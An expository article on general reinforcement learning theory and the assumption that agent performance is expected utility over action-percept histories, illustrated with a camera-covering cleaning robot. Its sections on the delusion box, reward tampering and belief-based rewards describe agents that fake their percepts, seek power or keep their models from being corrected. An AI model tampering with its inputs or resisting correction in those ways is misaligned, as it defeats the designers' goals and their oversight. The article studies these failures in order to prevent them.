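# Agent performance as a true utility function over action-observation histories

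## Actions, percepts and histories: the setting of the assumption

In the mathematical theory of artificial intelligence, an agent is anything that receives inputs and produces outputs over time, such as a chess program, a robot or a person. In *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Hutter (2012) finds this perspective useful for organizing a scattered field, but warns that it is only a framework, not a theory of intelligence. Researchers also need a score to measure how well an agent does.

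Much of the formal work on advanced agents measures performance in the same way. It assumes a correct utility function, which assigns a number to every possible history of the agent's actions and percepts, and scores the agent by the expected value of that number. Proofs about whether an agent will rewrite its own goals, or how much it loses through small errors of judgement, concern this score.

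The setting comes from general reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning is the study of agents that learn by trial and error from a numerical reward, and in the general version theorists drop most of the usual simplifying conditions on the agent's environment.

### One cycle of the loop

Time advances in steps numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on. At step $t$ the agent chooses an action $a_t$ from a finite set $\mathcal{A}$. The environment, which is everything outside the agent, then returns a percept $e_t$ from a finite set $\mathcal{E}$. The percept is all that the agent receives in that step. In reinforcement learning, it consists of an observation and a reward.

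Leike (2016), in *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning*, illustrates the cycle with a robot whose actions move its motors and send data over a network, and whose observations come from cameras and other sensors. The reward might come from a human supervisor or from a module that checks whether the robot has reached a preset goal. Dividing the robot's interaction with the world into discrete steps fits its electronics, which run at discrete frequencies, though Leike admits that it looks unnatural because the world changes continuously.

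The loop also separates the agent from its environment, with actions going out, percepts coming back and nothing else passing between them. This dualistic model fits a program that plays chess or Go. It fits a physical robot less well, because the robot's computer is part of the world and the robot's own arm can reach it. In *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify*, Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak (2020) keep this separation even though they study agents that alter their own code. They model each alteration as a special action, as a stopgap until someone works out an adequate theory of agents that are part of their environment.

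### A robot with two actions

A much simpler robot can either clean the room or cover its own camera at each step. Its percept is a single word, "tidy" or "messy", so $\mathcal{A} = \{\text{clean}, \text{cover}\}$ and $\mathcal{E} = \{\text{tidy}, \text{messy}\}$, with no separate reward. When the robot cleans, the percept is "tidy" with probability 0.8 and "messy" with probability 0.2, independently at each step. When it covers the camera, the percept is always "tidy", whatever the floor looks like.

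A history is the sequence of actions and percepts so far, in order. Here is one of three steps:

clean, tidy, clean, messy, cover, tidy

The robot cleaned and saw a tidy room, cleaned again and saw a mess, and then covered its camera. Two actions and two percepts make four pairs at each step, which gives $4^3 = 64$ three-step histories. The pair "cover, messy" never occurs, so only $3^3 = 27$ of these histories can happen. The set of all finite histories, including the empty one before the first action, is usually written $(\mathcal{A} \times \mathcal{E})^*$, and the set of infinite histories is written $(\mathcal{A} \times \mathcal{E})^\infty$.

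A policy, $\pi$, is a rule that gives the agent's next action for every finite history, including histories the agent will never encounter. For the robot's first three actions, a policy must specify one action at the start, four for the one-step histories and sixteen for the two-step histories. The robot has two buttons, so there are two choices for each of these 21 histories and $2^{21}$ possible policies, about two million. Leike lets a policy assign probabilities to actions, while *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) uses policies that pick a single action. For most purposes the policy is the agent, since the mathematics uses nothing else about the agent's internals.

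An environment, $\mu$, is a rule that assigns a probability to each possible next percept, given a history and the action that follows it. These probabilities may depend on anything in the past, but not on future actions.

A belief, $\rho$, has the same mathematical form as an environment and a different meaning: it holds the probabilities that the agent assigns to the next percept, and they may be wrong. The robot's belief is accurate. For every history $h$,

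$$\rho(\text{tidy} \mid h, \text{clean}) = 0.8, \qquad \rho(\text{tidy} \mid h, \text{cover}) = 1,$$

and the environment has the same probabilities. Everitt and colleagues work with the belief alone and take their expectations over it. They also require a belief to leave every percept some chance, so a strict version of the robot would need a sliver of probability for "messy" behind a covered camera. The figures would hardly move.

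A policy and a belief together fix the probability of every history. Write $h_{k-1}$ for the history of the first $k-1$ steps. Then

$$\rho^{\pi}(a_1 e_1 \dots a_t e_t) = \prod_{k=1}^{t} \pi(a_k \mid h_{k-1}) \, \rho(e_k \mid h_{k-1} a_k),$$

which is to say: go through the history step by step and multiply the chance of each action by the chance of the percept that came after it. Suppose the robot cleans until the first "messy" and keeps its camera covered from then on. Each action then has probability 1, only the percepts contribute, and the 27 possible histories shrink to four.

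| Three-step history | Probability |
|---|---|
| clean, tidy, clean, tidy, clean, tidy | 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.512 |
| clean, tidy, clean, tidy, clean, messy | 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.128 |
| clean, tidy, clean, messy, cover, tidy | 0.8 × 0.2 × 1 = 0.16 |
| clean, messy, cover, tidy, cover, tidy | 0.2 × 1 × 1 = 0.2 |

Hibbard (2012), in *Model-based Utility Functions*, does almost the same calculation for an environment that the agent's actions do not affect. There, the pattern in the third row has probability 0.8 × 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.128. The probability is higher for the robot because covering the camera makes the last percept certain.

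### No repetition and no full view

Most work in reinforcement learning starts from a Markov decision process, an environment in which the next percept depends only on the latest percept and action. The percepts then serve as states of the world, and an agent can learn by visiting each state many times. In the general setting, an agent can't rely on repeat visits, because the history grows by one action-percept pair at every step and so never occurs twice in a run. What followed one moment may also not follow a similar-looking one.

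Leike lists the usual conditions that general reinforcement learning does not assume. Full observability means the agent needs no memory to act optimally. Finiteness means the environment has only finitely many states. Ergodicity means the agent can recover from any mistake. Everyday situations can violate these conditions. A shopper in a supermarket lacks full observability and has to remember what is missing at home, because the kitchen is out of sight. Ergodicity can also fail, since an agent that loses a video game can play again, but a robot that drives off a cliff may not get the chance to learn from its mistake.

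The cleaning robot lacks a full view of its environment, since the pair "cover, tidy" carries no information about the floor. It also uses memory. Under the policy in the table, it cleans after one "tidy" and stays covered after another, depending on what came earlier. In other respects, the example is simpler than the setting allows. For instance, the chance of a tidy room could fall a little each time the robot cleaned, as its brush wore down. The definitions would need no change, since $\mu$ takes the entire history as its input.

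Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, note that without the Markov property and similar simplifications it is difficult to prove that an agent is objectively optimal or that its behaviour converges. Some assumption is still needed, and Leike's is that the true environment belongs to a known countable class, such as the class of all computable environments. Leike considers this weak so long as the class is large. It is certainly weaker than assuming that the world has finitely many states.

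### The assumption in one sentence

The assumption is that an agent's performance is the expected value of the one true utility function over the histories the agent's policy may produce. This function adds up a discounted number for each time step. The best agent is the one with the greatest expected utility.

That sentence contains five separate commitments. The first and most basic is a function on histories, $\tilde{u} : (\mathcal{A} \times \mathcal{E})^\infty \to \mathbb{R}$, which gives each complete run a single number, so that any two runs can be compared. The second is a sum over steps. The robot might earn 1 for each "tidy" and 0 for each "messy", with later steps counting for less. The third is an expectation, which weights each run by its probability, as in the table, because chance affects which run occurs. The fourth is a maximum over policies, which makes the score a standard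 of rational behaviour. The fifth is the claim that the function is the true one, meaning that a higher number really is a better performance.

If "tidy" earns 1, a robot that always covers its camera earns the full mark at every step, while one that always cleans earns it four times in five. No calculation inside the model can show that something has gone wrong, because that judgement depends on a view about what the score was for.

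One can accept some of these commitments without the others. Wyeth and Hutter, for example, define utility as a function on histories and maximize over policies, but they do not require utility to be a sum of rewards, and they compare more than one way of taking the expectation.

### Where the assumption comes from

Frank Ramsey in 1931, and John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern in the 1940s, formalised the idea that a rational agent maximises expected utility. In 1995 Russell and Subramanian, in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents*, applied this idea to an agent that acts over time. They defined a utility function $U$ on state histories, the sequences of states the environment passes through, and averaged the result over the environments a designer thinks possible. A perfectly rational agent has the agent function (their term for a policy) with the highest average.

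Russell and Subramanian placed the utility function $U$ outside both the agent and its environment. It defines the designer's problem, and the agent need not contain any representation of it. They also defined $U$ on states rather than on percepts, which reach the agent through a "perceptual filter". A mess that the agent cannot see because its camera is covered can therefore still lower the score.

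They also did not recommend perfect rationality as a goal, because working out the best action takes time. A chess program that finds the perfect move after its clock has run out has lost the game. They proposed keeping the utility function and maximising it over the programs that a given machine can run.

*A Theory of Universal Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Complexity* (Hutter, 2000) moved the score into the percept. Each input to the agent has a regular part and a "credit", now usually called a reward, and utility is the sum of future credits. The agent, known as AIXI, maximises the expected sum, taking every computable environment into account. Hutter chose this design because people would eventually be the environment and would want to decide what is good and bad. The paper also claims that most if not all facets of intelligence amount to maximising some utility function,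 an idea behind much later work. Hutter conceded in the same passage that nobody knows this function in advance, except in special cases.

When reward arrives through the agent's own inputs, however, the agent may find it easier to interfere with those inputs than to do the job. Dewey (2011), in *Learning What to Value*, argued that agents built to maximise reward will alter their surroundings to obtain it, whether or not they achieve what their designers intended, and proposed that the agent learn its utility function as it interacts with its environment. Hibbard, in a paper submitted the same year, defined utility as any function from finite histories to numbers between 0 and 1. Reward is then the special case in which the function returns the latest reward and ignores the rest of the history. Hibbard wanted the agent to infer a model of the world from its history and compute utility from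 that model. This brings back something like Russell and Subramanian's states, but only as the agent reconstructs them.

In 2016, Everitt and colleagues explicitly defined an agent's performance as its expected utility according to the utility function it starts with. They noted that they were "tacitly assuming" that this function captures what people want from the agent. In 2020, Tětek and colleagues adopted the model and set out its assumptions in a numbered list, including the bound on utility per step, the discounting, and the separation between agent and environment.

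The set-up remains standard. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) extends it to several agents, each with a history of its own actions and percepts, and *A Model-Free Universal AI* (2026) starts from the same action set, percept space, histories and policies. In both, the percept includes a reward between 0 and 1. More general utility functions have had less attention. Wyeth and Hutter believe that in 2025 they were the first to rigorously formulate a wide class of them for agents of this kind and to define the best policy by expected utility.

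## Utility as a function of the whole history

The most basic of the five commitments is that an agent's performance depends on its history and on nothing else. A utility function on histories can respond to patterns that no single moment shows. Suppose the cleaning robot works for a caretaker who can live with one messy step but not with two in a row. Two runs of four steps, both spent entirely on cleaning, might bring these percepts:

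tidy, messy, tidy, messy

tidy, tidy, messy, messy

Both runs have two tidy steps, but the caretaker prefers the run that keeps the messes apart. A utility function over histories can express this preference because its input includes the order of events.

The per-step utility $u$ takes the history up to the current step and returns a number between 0 and 1, so the same percept can receive 1 after one history and 0 after another. For the caretaker, $u$ is 0 when the last two percepts are both "messy" and 1 otherwise. Such functions can reward any behaviour, but they take as input only the robot's actions and the words from its camera, not the state of the floor itself.

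### Rewards, surprises and forbidden actions

When utility is just the latest reward, $u(h_t) = r_t$, it doesn't take the agent's actions as input. *Convergence of Expected Utility for Universal AI* (2009) uses a broader function of the whole infinite sequence of percepts, but this also leaves out the actions. The robot's histories "clean, tidy, clean, tidy" and "cover, tidy, cover, tidy" contain the same percepts, so any function of percepts alone must give them the same utility.

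A knowledge-seeking agent has no goal in the world at all. It values histories that it considered improbable, because a surprising percept rules out more hypotheses about the environment. Everitt and colleagues fit this agent into their framework with the utility function

$$u(h) = 1 - \rho(h),$$

where $\rho(h)$ is the probability that the agent gave to the percepts in $h$, given its actions. If the robot covers its camera three times, it gets "tidy, tidy, tidy" with probability 1 and earns 0. If it cleans three times, three tidy percepts have probability 0.512 and earn 0.488, while three messy ones have probability 0.008 and earn 0.992. The average over all eight possible outcomes is $1 - (0.8^2 + 0.2^2)^3$, or about 0.69.

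Yet the robot's belief is already accurate, so it has nothing left to learn. Its 0.69 comes entirely from chance, and it would get more from a floor that was tidy half the time. *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking* (2015) describes this fault in a similar agent, the entropy-seeking agent, which noise distracts from telling environments apart. An information-seeking agent avoids the fault by valuing the expected change in its beliefs about which environment it is in. The robot has only one hypothesis, so that change is zero whatever it does.

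A third kind of function depends on what the agent has done. When every "tidy" percept earns 1, covering the camera yields more utility than cleaning. This changes if utility is 1 only when the latest percept is "tidy" and the action "cover" appears nowhere in the history. Cleaning still earns 0.8 per step, but covering earns 0 at that step and at every later one.

Everitt and colleagues consider the main advantage of utility functions over rewards to be that the agent's own actions can be part of the goal, which can stop the agent from manipulating its reward signal. A human supervisor could also withhold reward from a robot that covers its camera, but a capable agent may be able to tamper with the reward before receiving it. A utility function applied to the record of actions and percepts does not depend on a reward signal reaching the agent.

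Wyeth and Hutter go further and remove rewards from the percept. They suggest that AIXI's drive to maximise reward would lead it to seek power at its creators' expense, whatever rewards they chose to give, and that a utility function users can specify may be preferable for AI alignment. Their framework covers both agents that maximise the sum of rewards and knowledge-seeking agents.

### The delusion box

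In *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (2011), Ring and Orseau built tampering with percepts into the formal setting by dividing the environment into two parts. The inner environment is the ordinary world, which produces an observation $o$ at each step. A delusion box sits between that world and the agent and applies a function $d$ to the observation, so the agent receives $d(o)$ instead of $o$.

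The agent writes $d$ itself. Each of its actions has two parts, a program for the box and an ordinary action for the inner environment. At first the box passes observations through unchanged. The inner environment has no access to the program, so it does not react to what the agent does with the box. The robot's "cover" action is a crude version in which $d$ turns every observation into "tidy", but the robot must give up a turn of cleaning to use it.

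Ring and Orseau then asked which of four agents would use the box.

The reinforcement-learning agent uses it to replace its reward with 1, the maximum. Let $p$ be the probability the agent assigns to there being a delusion box, and let $\bar r$ be the average reward it expects if it leaves the box alone. Using the box is worth at least $p$ per step, since the trick works whenever the box exists. Leaving it alone is worth at most $p\bar r + (1-p)$, even if the agent would earn full reward in every world without a box. So the agent turns to the box, at the latest, when

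$$p > \frac{1}{2 - \bar r}.$$

For a robot that expects 0.8 per step from honest cleaning, the threshold is 1/1.2, or about 83%. Ring and Orseau assume the agent has explored enough to become as confident as it needs to be.

The goal-seeking agent receives its utility once, when its observations satisfy some goal, and each step of delay halves the value. Suppose that reaching the goal in the world takes ten steps, while the shortest sequence of observations that would satisfy it takes three. If the agent gives the box a probability of $p$, faking the sequence is worth at least $p \times 2^{-3}$, and reaching the goal in the world is worth at most $2^{-10}$. The agent will therefore fake the sequence if $p$ is more than 1 in 128.

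The prediction-seeking agent gets a utility of 1 for each observation it predicts correctly. It programs the box to output something predictable, because it would keep making errors if it observed the real world.

Only the knowledge-seeking agent avoids using the box constantly. It can already predict the output of a program it has just written, so the box would prevent it from ruling out further hypotheses about the inner environment.

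Ring and Orseau support these results with arguments that are less rigorous than proofs. They argue for the last result assuming the agent already knows its true environment, but they expect a learning agent to behave similarly.

A reinforcement-learning agent that uses the delusion box can overwrite its reward and still observe the world, whereas the goal-seeking and prediction-seeking agents have to replace their observations, and so can no longer observe it. Ring and Orseau also consider environments that can rewrite the agent's code. There, a reinforcement-learning agent with a delusion box is guaranteed its reward as long as its code stays intact. In the special case they work through, its best behaviour is the same as that of an agent whose only task is to survive.

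The knowledge-seeking agent resists the box because its utility depends on its actions as well as its observations, whereas the reward and the goal depend on observations alone. The quantity $\rho(h)$ is the probability of the percepts given the actions, so once the agent has set the box to output "tidy", the percept "tidy" is certain. This supports Everitt and colleagues' point about actions, although Hibbard objects that the knowledge-seeking agent is too specialised to be a general solution. People who build an agent usually want it to do something other than learn.

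### Two worlds, one history

A rule against covering the camera prevents only that action. If the robot has a third action, "turn", which points the camera at a clean wall, it can still earn 1 at every step, because the percept is always "tidy" and "cover" never appears in the history. Its designer can forbid turning as well, but the list of forbidden actions has to be complete, because an agent that maximises expected utility will take any action missing from the list that yields the most expected utility.

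A longer list does not help if the robot has done nothing wrong. Suppose that a sheet may slip over the lens before the first step, without the robot noticing, and that the percept is then always "tidy". The robot cleans three times and gets three tidy percepts. In one world the lens is clear and the floor really was tidy each time. In another the sheet is down and the floor is a mess. Both worlds produce the history

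clean, tidy, clean, tidy, clean, tidy

and a function gives one output for one input. Every history utility function, however cleverly someone designs it, must therefore give these two runs the same score. Adding the agent's actions to the input makes the history richer, but it still contains only what passed between the agent and its environment.

The history does hold some evidence about the sheet. If the sheet falls with probability 0.05, then after $n$ tidy percepts in a row the probability that it covers the lens is

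$$\frac{0.05}{0.05 + 0.95 \times 0.8^n}.$$

This comes to 9% after three steps, 33% after ten and 82% after twenty. A long run of tidy percepts suggests that the camera has stopped working. A utility function that only counts tidy percepts doesn't account for this, so it assigns the highest utility to the histories in which the camera is most likely to have failed.

A designer can also make the agent gather evidence. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (2019) notes that a reward function can withhold reward until the task is clearly complete, which gives the agent a reason to produce histories that show this, provided that such histories are possible. The robot might have a "test" action that holds a dirty cloth in front of the lens. The robot then observes "messy" if the lens is clear and "tidy" if it is covered. If "tidy" earns 1 only when the latest test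 returned "messy", the run under the sheet earns nothing. The two worlds now produce different histories, so a history utility function can score them differently. If no available action would ever reveal the sheet, the histories would be the same and the function could not distinguish the worlds.

### Inferring the world and scoring the inference

Hibbard wanted an agent to compute its utility from a model, in the same way that people judge things they cannot see. When he wrote the paper, his dogs were out of sight, but he was confident that they were in the kitchen, resting and reasonably happy. He based that judgement on a mental model of the house, built from earlier observations. A film on television does not distort such a model, because the viewer knows that the film is make-believe.

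To begin with, the agent spends a training period learning about its environment. Hibbard gives it a separate training utility function for this, which motivates it to explore. From the resulting history $h$, the agent selects the program $q$ that best explains what it has observed:

$$\lambda(h) = \underset{q}{\operatorname{argmax}} \; P(h \mid q)\, \rho(q).$$

Here $P(h \mid q)$ is the probability that program $q$ produces the observations in $h$ when it receives the actions in $h$, and $\rho(q)$ is a prior probability that favours shorter programs. No known algorithm finds the best program in general, so a real agent would have to use a good approximation.

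The chosen program has internal variables, some of which should correspond to things in the world. The designer cannot name these variables in advance because the agent has not learned them yet. The utility function therefore starts with a specification, such as a description or a set of pictures, which the agent matches to a variable in the model. In Hibbard's example, the function is 1 when John Smith is healthy and 0 otherwise, so the agent must find both John Smith and his health in its model.

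The model is usually uncertain about its own internal states, even given the full history. The agent therefore averages over the possible sequences of states $z$:

$$u(h) = \sum_{z} P(z \mid h, q)\, u_q(h, z).$$

From there, the agent maximises expected utility as before.

For the robot, the relevant variable is the state of the floor. Suppose it has learned that the floor is tidy with probability 0.8 at a step when it cleans and 0.3 at a step when it doesn't. The table compares three utility functions over three steps by adding up the expected utilities, without accounting for the sheet.

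| Policy | Percept is "tidy" | Percept is "tidy" and camera never covered | Floor is tidy, according to the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always clean | 2.4 | 2.4 | 2.4 |
| Clean until the first "messy", then cover | 2.51 | 1.95 | 2.12 |
| Always cover | 3 | 0 | 0.9 |
| Always turn to the wall | 3 | 3 | 0.9 |

Only the model-based function ranks cleaning highest without a list of forbidden actions. Covering and turning don't change the floor, so this function assigns both little utility.

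When a sheet may be covering the lens, the utility of a tidy percept depends on how likely the history makes that possibility. After ten rounds of cleaning and ten tidy percepts, the robot assigns probability 0.67 to a clear lens, in which case the floor is tidy, and 0.33 to a covered lens, in which case the floor is tidy with probability 0.8. The utility of the latest step is $0.67 + 0.33 \times 0.8$, or about 0.93. This utility is still a function of the history and still assigns one number to both worlds, but the number now estimates whether the floor is tidy.

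Hibbard tested the idea on two small artificial environments. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (Hibbard, 2015) describes the simpler one in full. A hidden bit keeps its value for four steps, and then the environment draws a new value at random. The agent tries to guess the bit's next value. It normally observes the bit, but it can also override the observation with a value it chooses, which acts as a delusion box.

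An agent in this environment can discover that the bit and the observation are separate. If it overrides the observation for a step or two and then stops, the old value comes back, so something other than the observation must have stored it. The agent's model therefore needs a variable for the bit, and the agent's utility is 1 when its guess matches that variable. With the override off, the agent is right on three steps out of four and has an even chance on the remaining one, for an average utility of 0.875. With the override on, it is right only half the time, so it leaves the override off.

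If utility depended on whether the guess matched the observation, the ranking would flip. The agent could guess any value, make the observation agree, and earn 1 at every step. The task and the agent's information are the same in both cases, so the choice depends entirely on whether the utility function refers to the observation or to the variable behind it.

This construction needs actions in the history because an agent can work out that the override blocks its view only if the history records when it used the override. Hibbard therefore sees no contradiction with Ring and Orseau, whose reward-seeking and goal-seeking agents have utility functions that omit actions.

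Hibbard explains that an agent with a model-based utility function has to keep observing because it needs accurate estimates of its environment. He allows one exception, which is that an agent with an accurate model of a deterministic environment no longer needs to observe. The exception is probably wider, because accurate estimates raise expected utility only when they change how the agent acts. In the guessing task, the agent needs them because the bit keeps changing and the agent has to match it. A robot that should clean at every step regardless of what it observes gains nothing by looking, and if it could cover its camera and clean in the same step, it would be indifferent to covering it. Model-based utility removes the agent's reason to deceive itself, but it provides a reason to observe only where observation is useful for the task.

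### When the model is wrong

A utility function that depends on a model inherits the model's mistakes. In *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions*, Hibbard (2013) accepts this but does not think it counts against the proposal in particular. Someone who mistakes a pistol for a hair dryer may die trying to dry their hair. Hibbard argues that an agent with a bad model has simpler and more serious problems than wireheading, a term that comes from experiments in which rats pressed a lever to stimulate the reward centres of their own brains.

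The reply works for mistakes that also spoil the agent's predictions, because such an agent will fail at most things and its designers will notice. It works less well for an agent that predicts accurately but whose utility function misinterprets the model. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* examines this case as a problem with belief-based rewards, where the reward function takes as input the agent's belief state, an internal summary of the history that the agent uses for planning. If the reward function misinterprets some belief states, the agent may be able to earn reward by entering them, which would create a delusion box between the model and the utility function rather than at the camera.

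The same work describes how a change in the model can cause such a misreading. One model might represent 90% confidence in the first of two states as (0.9, 0.1), and a later model might represent the same confidence as (0.1, 0.9). A reward function written for the first model would then encourage the opposite behaviour, though nothing in the world had changed. An agent that foresees this and judges the future by its present model may try to keep that model unchanged, even when further training would improve it. An agent that plans as though its present model will choose all its later actions has no reason to do this. For this second kind of agent, belief-based rewards solve the problem of percept tampering, provided that the reward function reads the belief states correctly.

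The model must also learn to keep track of the task. Training it only to predict future observations encourages this only if some possible observation would reveal how the task is going. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* gives the example of an agent that has to move diamonds. Its observations are accurate at first, and if they become corrupted, they can later return to normal. A model that ignored the diamonds' real positions would make bad predictions once the observations returned to normal, so the model learns to track those positions.

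The cleaning robot's model, however, may never include the state of the floor, which the utility function depends on. If the sheet never comes off and the robot has no other sensor, the floor's state does not affect any future percept, so including it would not help a model that learns only from prediction.

### When the model has no such variable

Improving an agent's model can also remove the variable that its utility function refers to. De Blanc (2011), in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, considers an agent that knows classical physics and whose goal is to keep a region of space at a certain temperature. Its utility function refers to the movement of atoms. The agent then adopts quantum physics, which makes its predictions more accurate. But atoms are not clearly defined objects in the new model and may not appear in it at all, so the agent can no longer evaluate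 its goal. De Blanc calls this an ontological crisis, where an ontology is the agent's model of what exists.

One option is to translate the goal. De Blanc tried this on an agent that believes it is in a corridor of four cells and wants to stand at the right-hand end. The agent can see whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. It then learns that the corridor has five cells.

De Blanc's method searches for a map $\phi$ that sends each state of the new model to a probability distribution over states of the old one. A new state's utility is the average of the old utilities under that distribution. To find $\phi$, a program also searches for a map in the other direction and adjusts the pair until each model predicts the other's movements and percepts well. The best result from ten random starting points matched each end of the new corridor to the same end of the old one, and matched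 the new middle cell about equally to the two old inner cells. The right-hand end therefore kept its utility of 1 and every other cell had 0, which is what most people would expect.

This was a favourable case, because the goal was a place the agent could recognise directly. Suppose the goal had been the third of the four cells, which looks just like the second. The same map would give a utility of 1 to the fourth of the five new cells and about 0.5 to the middle one. Whether those utilities are right depends on why anyone wanted the agent in the third cell, which neither model includes. De Blanc describes the method as ad hoc, applies it only to models with finitely many states, and says it would take too much computation for large ones.

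Hibbard's specifications have the same difficulty. A description may match no variable in the learned model, or it may match several. The agent then either fails or keeps exploring to find a match. Hibbard expects designers to know enough about the physical world to write specifications that work, and accepts that model-based utility is impossible when they know nothing about the environment. Human motives seem to work similarly, since a child first learns a model of the world and then attaches feelings to parts of it, such as its mother. But this comparison shows only that such matching can succeed. De Blanc lists how humans reinterpret their values in a new ontology as an open question.

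De Blanc points out that a utility function defined on percepts never needs translating, because the possible sequences of percepts stay the same however much the agent revises its model. He still finds this solution unsatisfactory, because designers care about changes in the world, and any signal the agent processes is only a proxy for those changes. If designers instead define utility over the world itself, the function may stop making sense when the agent revises its model.

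### Scoring the world itself

Russell and Subramanian avoid this choice by scoring the world's states. Two sequences of states can have different utilities even when the perceptual filter gives the agent the same percepts for both, so the tidy room and the mess under the sheet get different scores, as they should.

Hibbard agrees that this would be ideal but considers it impossible because agents have no direct access to their environments. This is a good objection if the agent has to calculate its own utility, but it doesn't apply to Russell and Subramanian, whose utility function belongs to the designer. For example, a caretaker can look at the floor even if the robot can't.

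Defining utility over states requires someone to specify the set of states in advance, which is easy for a known environment such as a chess game and much harder for an agent that might find itself in any computable world. Two programs that describe possible worlds may have no internal states in common, but both receive the agent's actions and return percepts. *AIXIjs* (2017), which describes a software demonstration of general reinforcement learning, includes a set of hidden states in its definition of an environment but then works only with the probabilities of percepts, because the agent has access to neither the states nor the rules that govern them. Histories are the standard input for utility largely because they are common to all the hypotheses.

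For the purpose of choosing a policy, the loss is smaller than it looks. Let $X$ be the world's sequence of states over a run of fixed length and $U(X)$ its utility, and define the utility of a history as the expected value of $U$ given that history:

$$\tilde u(h) = \mathbb{E}[U(X) \mid h].$$

Averaging over histories then gives

$$\mathbb{E}[U(X)] = \sum_h \rho^{\pi}(h)\, \tilde u(h),$$

so every policy has the same expected score under $\tilde u$ as under $U$. The same function $\tilde u$ serves for all policies, because once the actions and percepts are fixed, the policy that selected the actions carries no further information about the world. An agent can only base its choices on its history anyway, so a utility function on histories is enough to say which policy is best. Hibbard's average over internal states is a step-by-step version of this calculation, with a single learned model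 in place of the full belief.

However, $\tilde u$ cannot replace $U$ for judging an individual run. After ten tidy percepts, the robot's latest step scores 0.93 under $\tilde u$ whether or not the floor is tidy, but the caretaker can look at the floor and see whether it is.

The function $\tilde u$ depends on beliefs as well as preferences. Suppose two caretakers both care only about a tidy floor, but one thinks the sheet falls with probability 0.05 and the other thinks the probability is 0.001. After the same ten tidy percepts, the first gives the latest step a utility of 0.93 and the second gives it 0.998, so they have different utility functions on histories even though they want the same thing.

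## Adding up utility over time steps

A complete history has no end, but the agent has to choose its actions along the way. The second commitment deals with this by building the utility of a complete history $h_\infty$ out of per-step utilities. If $h_t$ is the history of the first $t$ steps, then

$$\tilde u(h_\infty) = \sum_{t=1}^{\infty} \gamma^{t-1} u(h_t) = u(h_1) + \gamma\, u(h_2) + \gamma^2 u(h_3) + \dots$$

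The discount factor $\gamma$ lies strictly between 0 and 1, so each step counts for less than the one before. The sum here starts with the first completed step, which counts in full. Papers often shift the index by one. Everitt and colleagues, for instance, start with the utility of the empty history. This multiplies every later term by an extra $\gamma$ but doesn't change the ranking of policies.

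No per-step utility exceeds 1, so the total is at most $S = 1 + \gamma + \gamma^2 + \dots$ Multiplying this sum by $\gamma$ removes its first term, so $\gamma S = S - 1$ and

$$S = \frac{1}{1-\gamma}.$$

The maximum total is 10 for $\gamma = 0.9$ and 100 for $\gamma = 0.99$, so a total of 8 is good under the first discount factor and very poor under the second.

Suppose again that each "tidy" earns the cleaning robot 1, and let $\gamma = 0.9$. A robot that always cleans averages 0.8 per step, for a discounted total of $0.8 \times 10 = 8$. One that always covers its camera gets the full 10. One that cleans until the first "messy" and then covers its camera has an expected reward of $1 - 0.2 \times 0.8^{t-1}$ at step $t$, for a discounted total of about 9.29.

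We restart the discount at the current step when we compute the value of a history. The robot that always cleans has a value of 8 after any history, however long. This is the sum of 0.8 from the next step and $0.9 \times 8 = 7.2$ from all later steps.

The discount factor also determines how far ahead it is useful to look. *General Discounting versus Average Reward* (Hutter, 2006) defines the effective horizon as the number of upcoming steps that together carry half of the remaining weight. It is 7 steps for $\gamma = 0.9$ and 69 steps for $\gamma = 0.99$.

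### Histories that agree for a long time

Take two histories that agree on their first $n$ steps and then diverge. Their first $n$ terms are equal, and each later pair of terms differs by at most 1 before discounting. The two utilities therefore differ by at most

$$\gamma^n + \gamma^{n+1} + \dots = \frac{\gamma^n}{1-\gamma}.$$

For $\gamma = 0.9$ and $n = 50$ this is about 0.05 out of a possible 10, so nothing that happens after step 50 can change the total by more than about half of one percent of the maximum. For $\gamma = 0.99$, what happens after step 50 can still change the total by about 60 out of a possible 100, and it takes about 524 steps to reduce this to half of one percent.

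This bound makes the utility function continuous, which means that histories that agree for long enough have nearly equal utility. Continuity is useful for learning. Yang, Littman and Carbin (2023), in *Computably Continuous Reinforcement-Learning Objectives are PAC-learnable*, consider an agent in an environment with finitely many states, all visible to the agent, which it can restart whenever it likes. They prove that for any continuous utility function, such an agent can find a nearly best policy with high probability, using a number of samples that it can bound in advance. ("PAC" stands for "probably approximately correct".)

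Their proof uses a horizon beyond which nothing can change the utility by more than the chosen tolerance. They ignore everything after that horizon and apply an existing algorithm for fixed-length tasks. One horizon works for all histories because each step has only finitely many possible outcomes. Continuity is sufficient but not necessary. The proof does not cover the general environments of the first section, where the agent may be unable to restart.

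### Goals that discounting changes

Suppose the caretaker has lost a ring in the room and wants the robot to find it, no matter when. The utility is 1 if the robot ever finds the ring and 0 if it never does. This function isn't continuous. For any $n$, a history in which the robot finds the ring at step $n+1$ can be identical for the first $n$ steps to one in which it never finds the ring, yet their utilities differ by 1.

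*Reinforcement Learning for Reachability* (Palasamudram, Svoboda and colleagues, 2026) describes what happens when a designer gives such a goal to an agent that discounts future rewards. As with Ring and Orseau's goal-seeking agent, each step of delay shrinks the reward of 1, so finding the ring at step $k$ is worth $\gamma^{k-1}$ in the indexing used here.

Discounting can change which policy is best. Suppose a hasty search finds the ring at step 1 with probability 0.5 and otherwise knocks it down a drain for good, while a careful search always finds it at step 10. The caretaker prefers the careful search because it always succeeds. But with $\gamma = 0.9$, the careful search has an expected discounted utility of $0.9^9$, or about 0.39, while the hasty one has 0.5.

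Raising $\gamma$ to 0.99 corrects the ranking, since the careful search is then worth 0.91. But if the careful search takes 70 steps, the hasty one ranks higher again. For every discount factor, some delay is long enough to reverse the ranking, and a designer who doesn't know the environment can't tell which discount factor is high enough.

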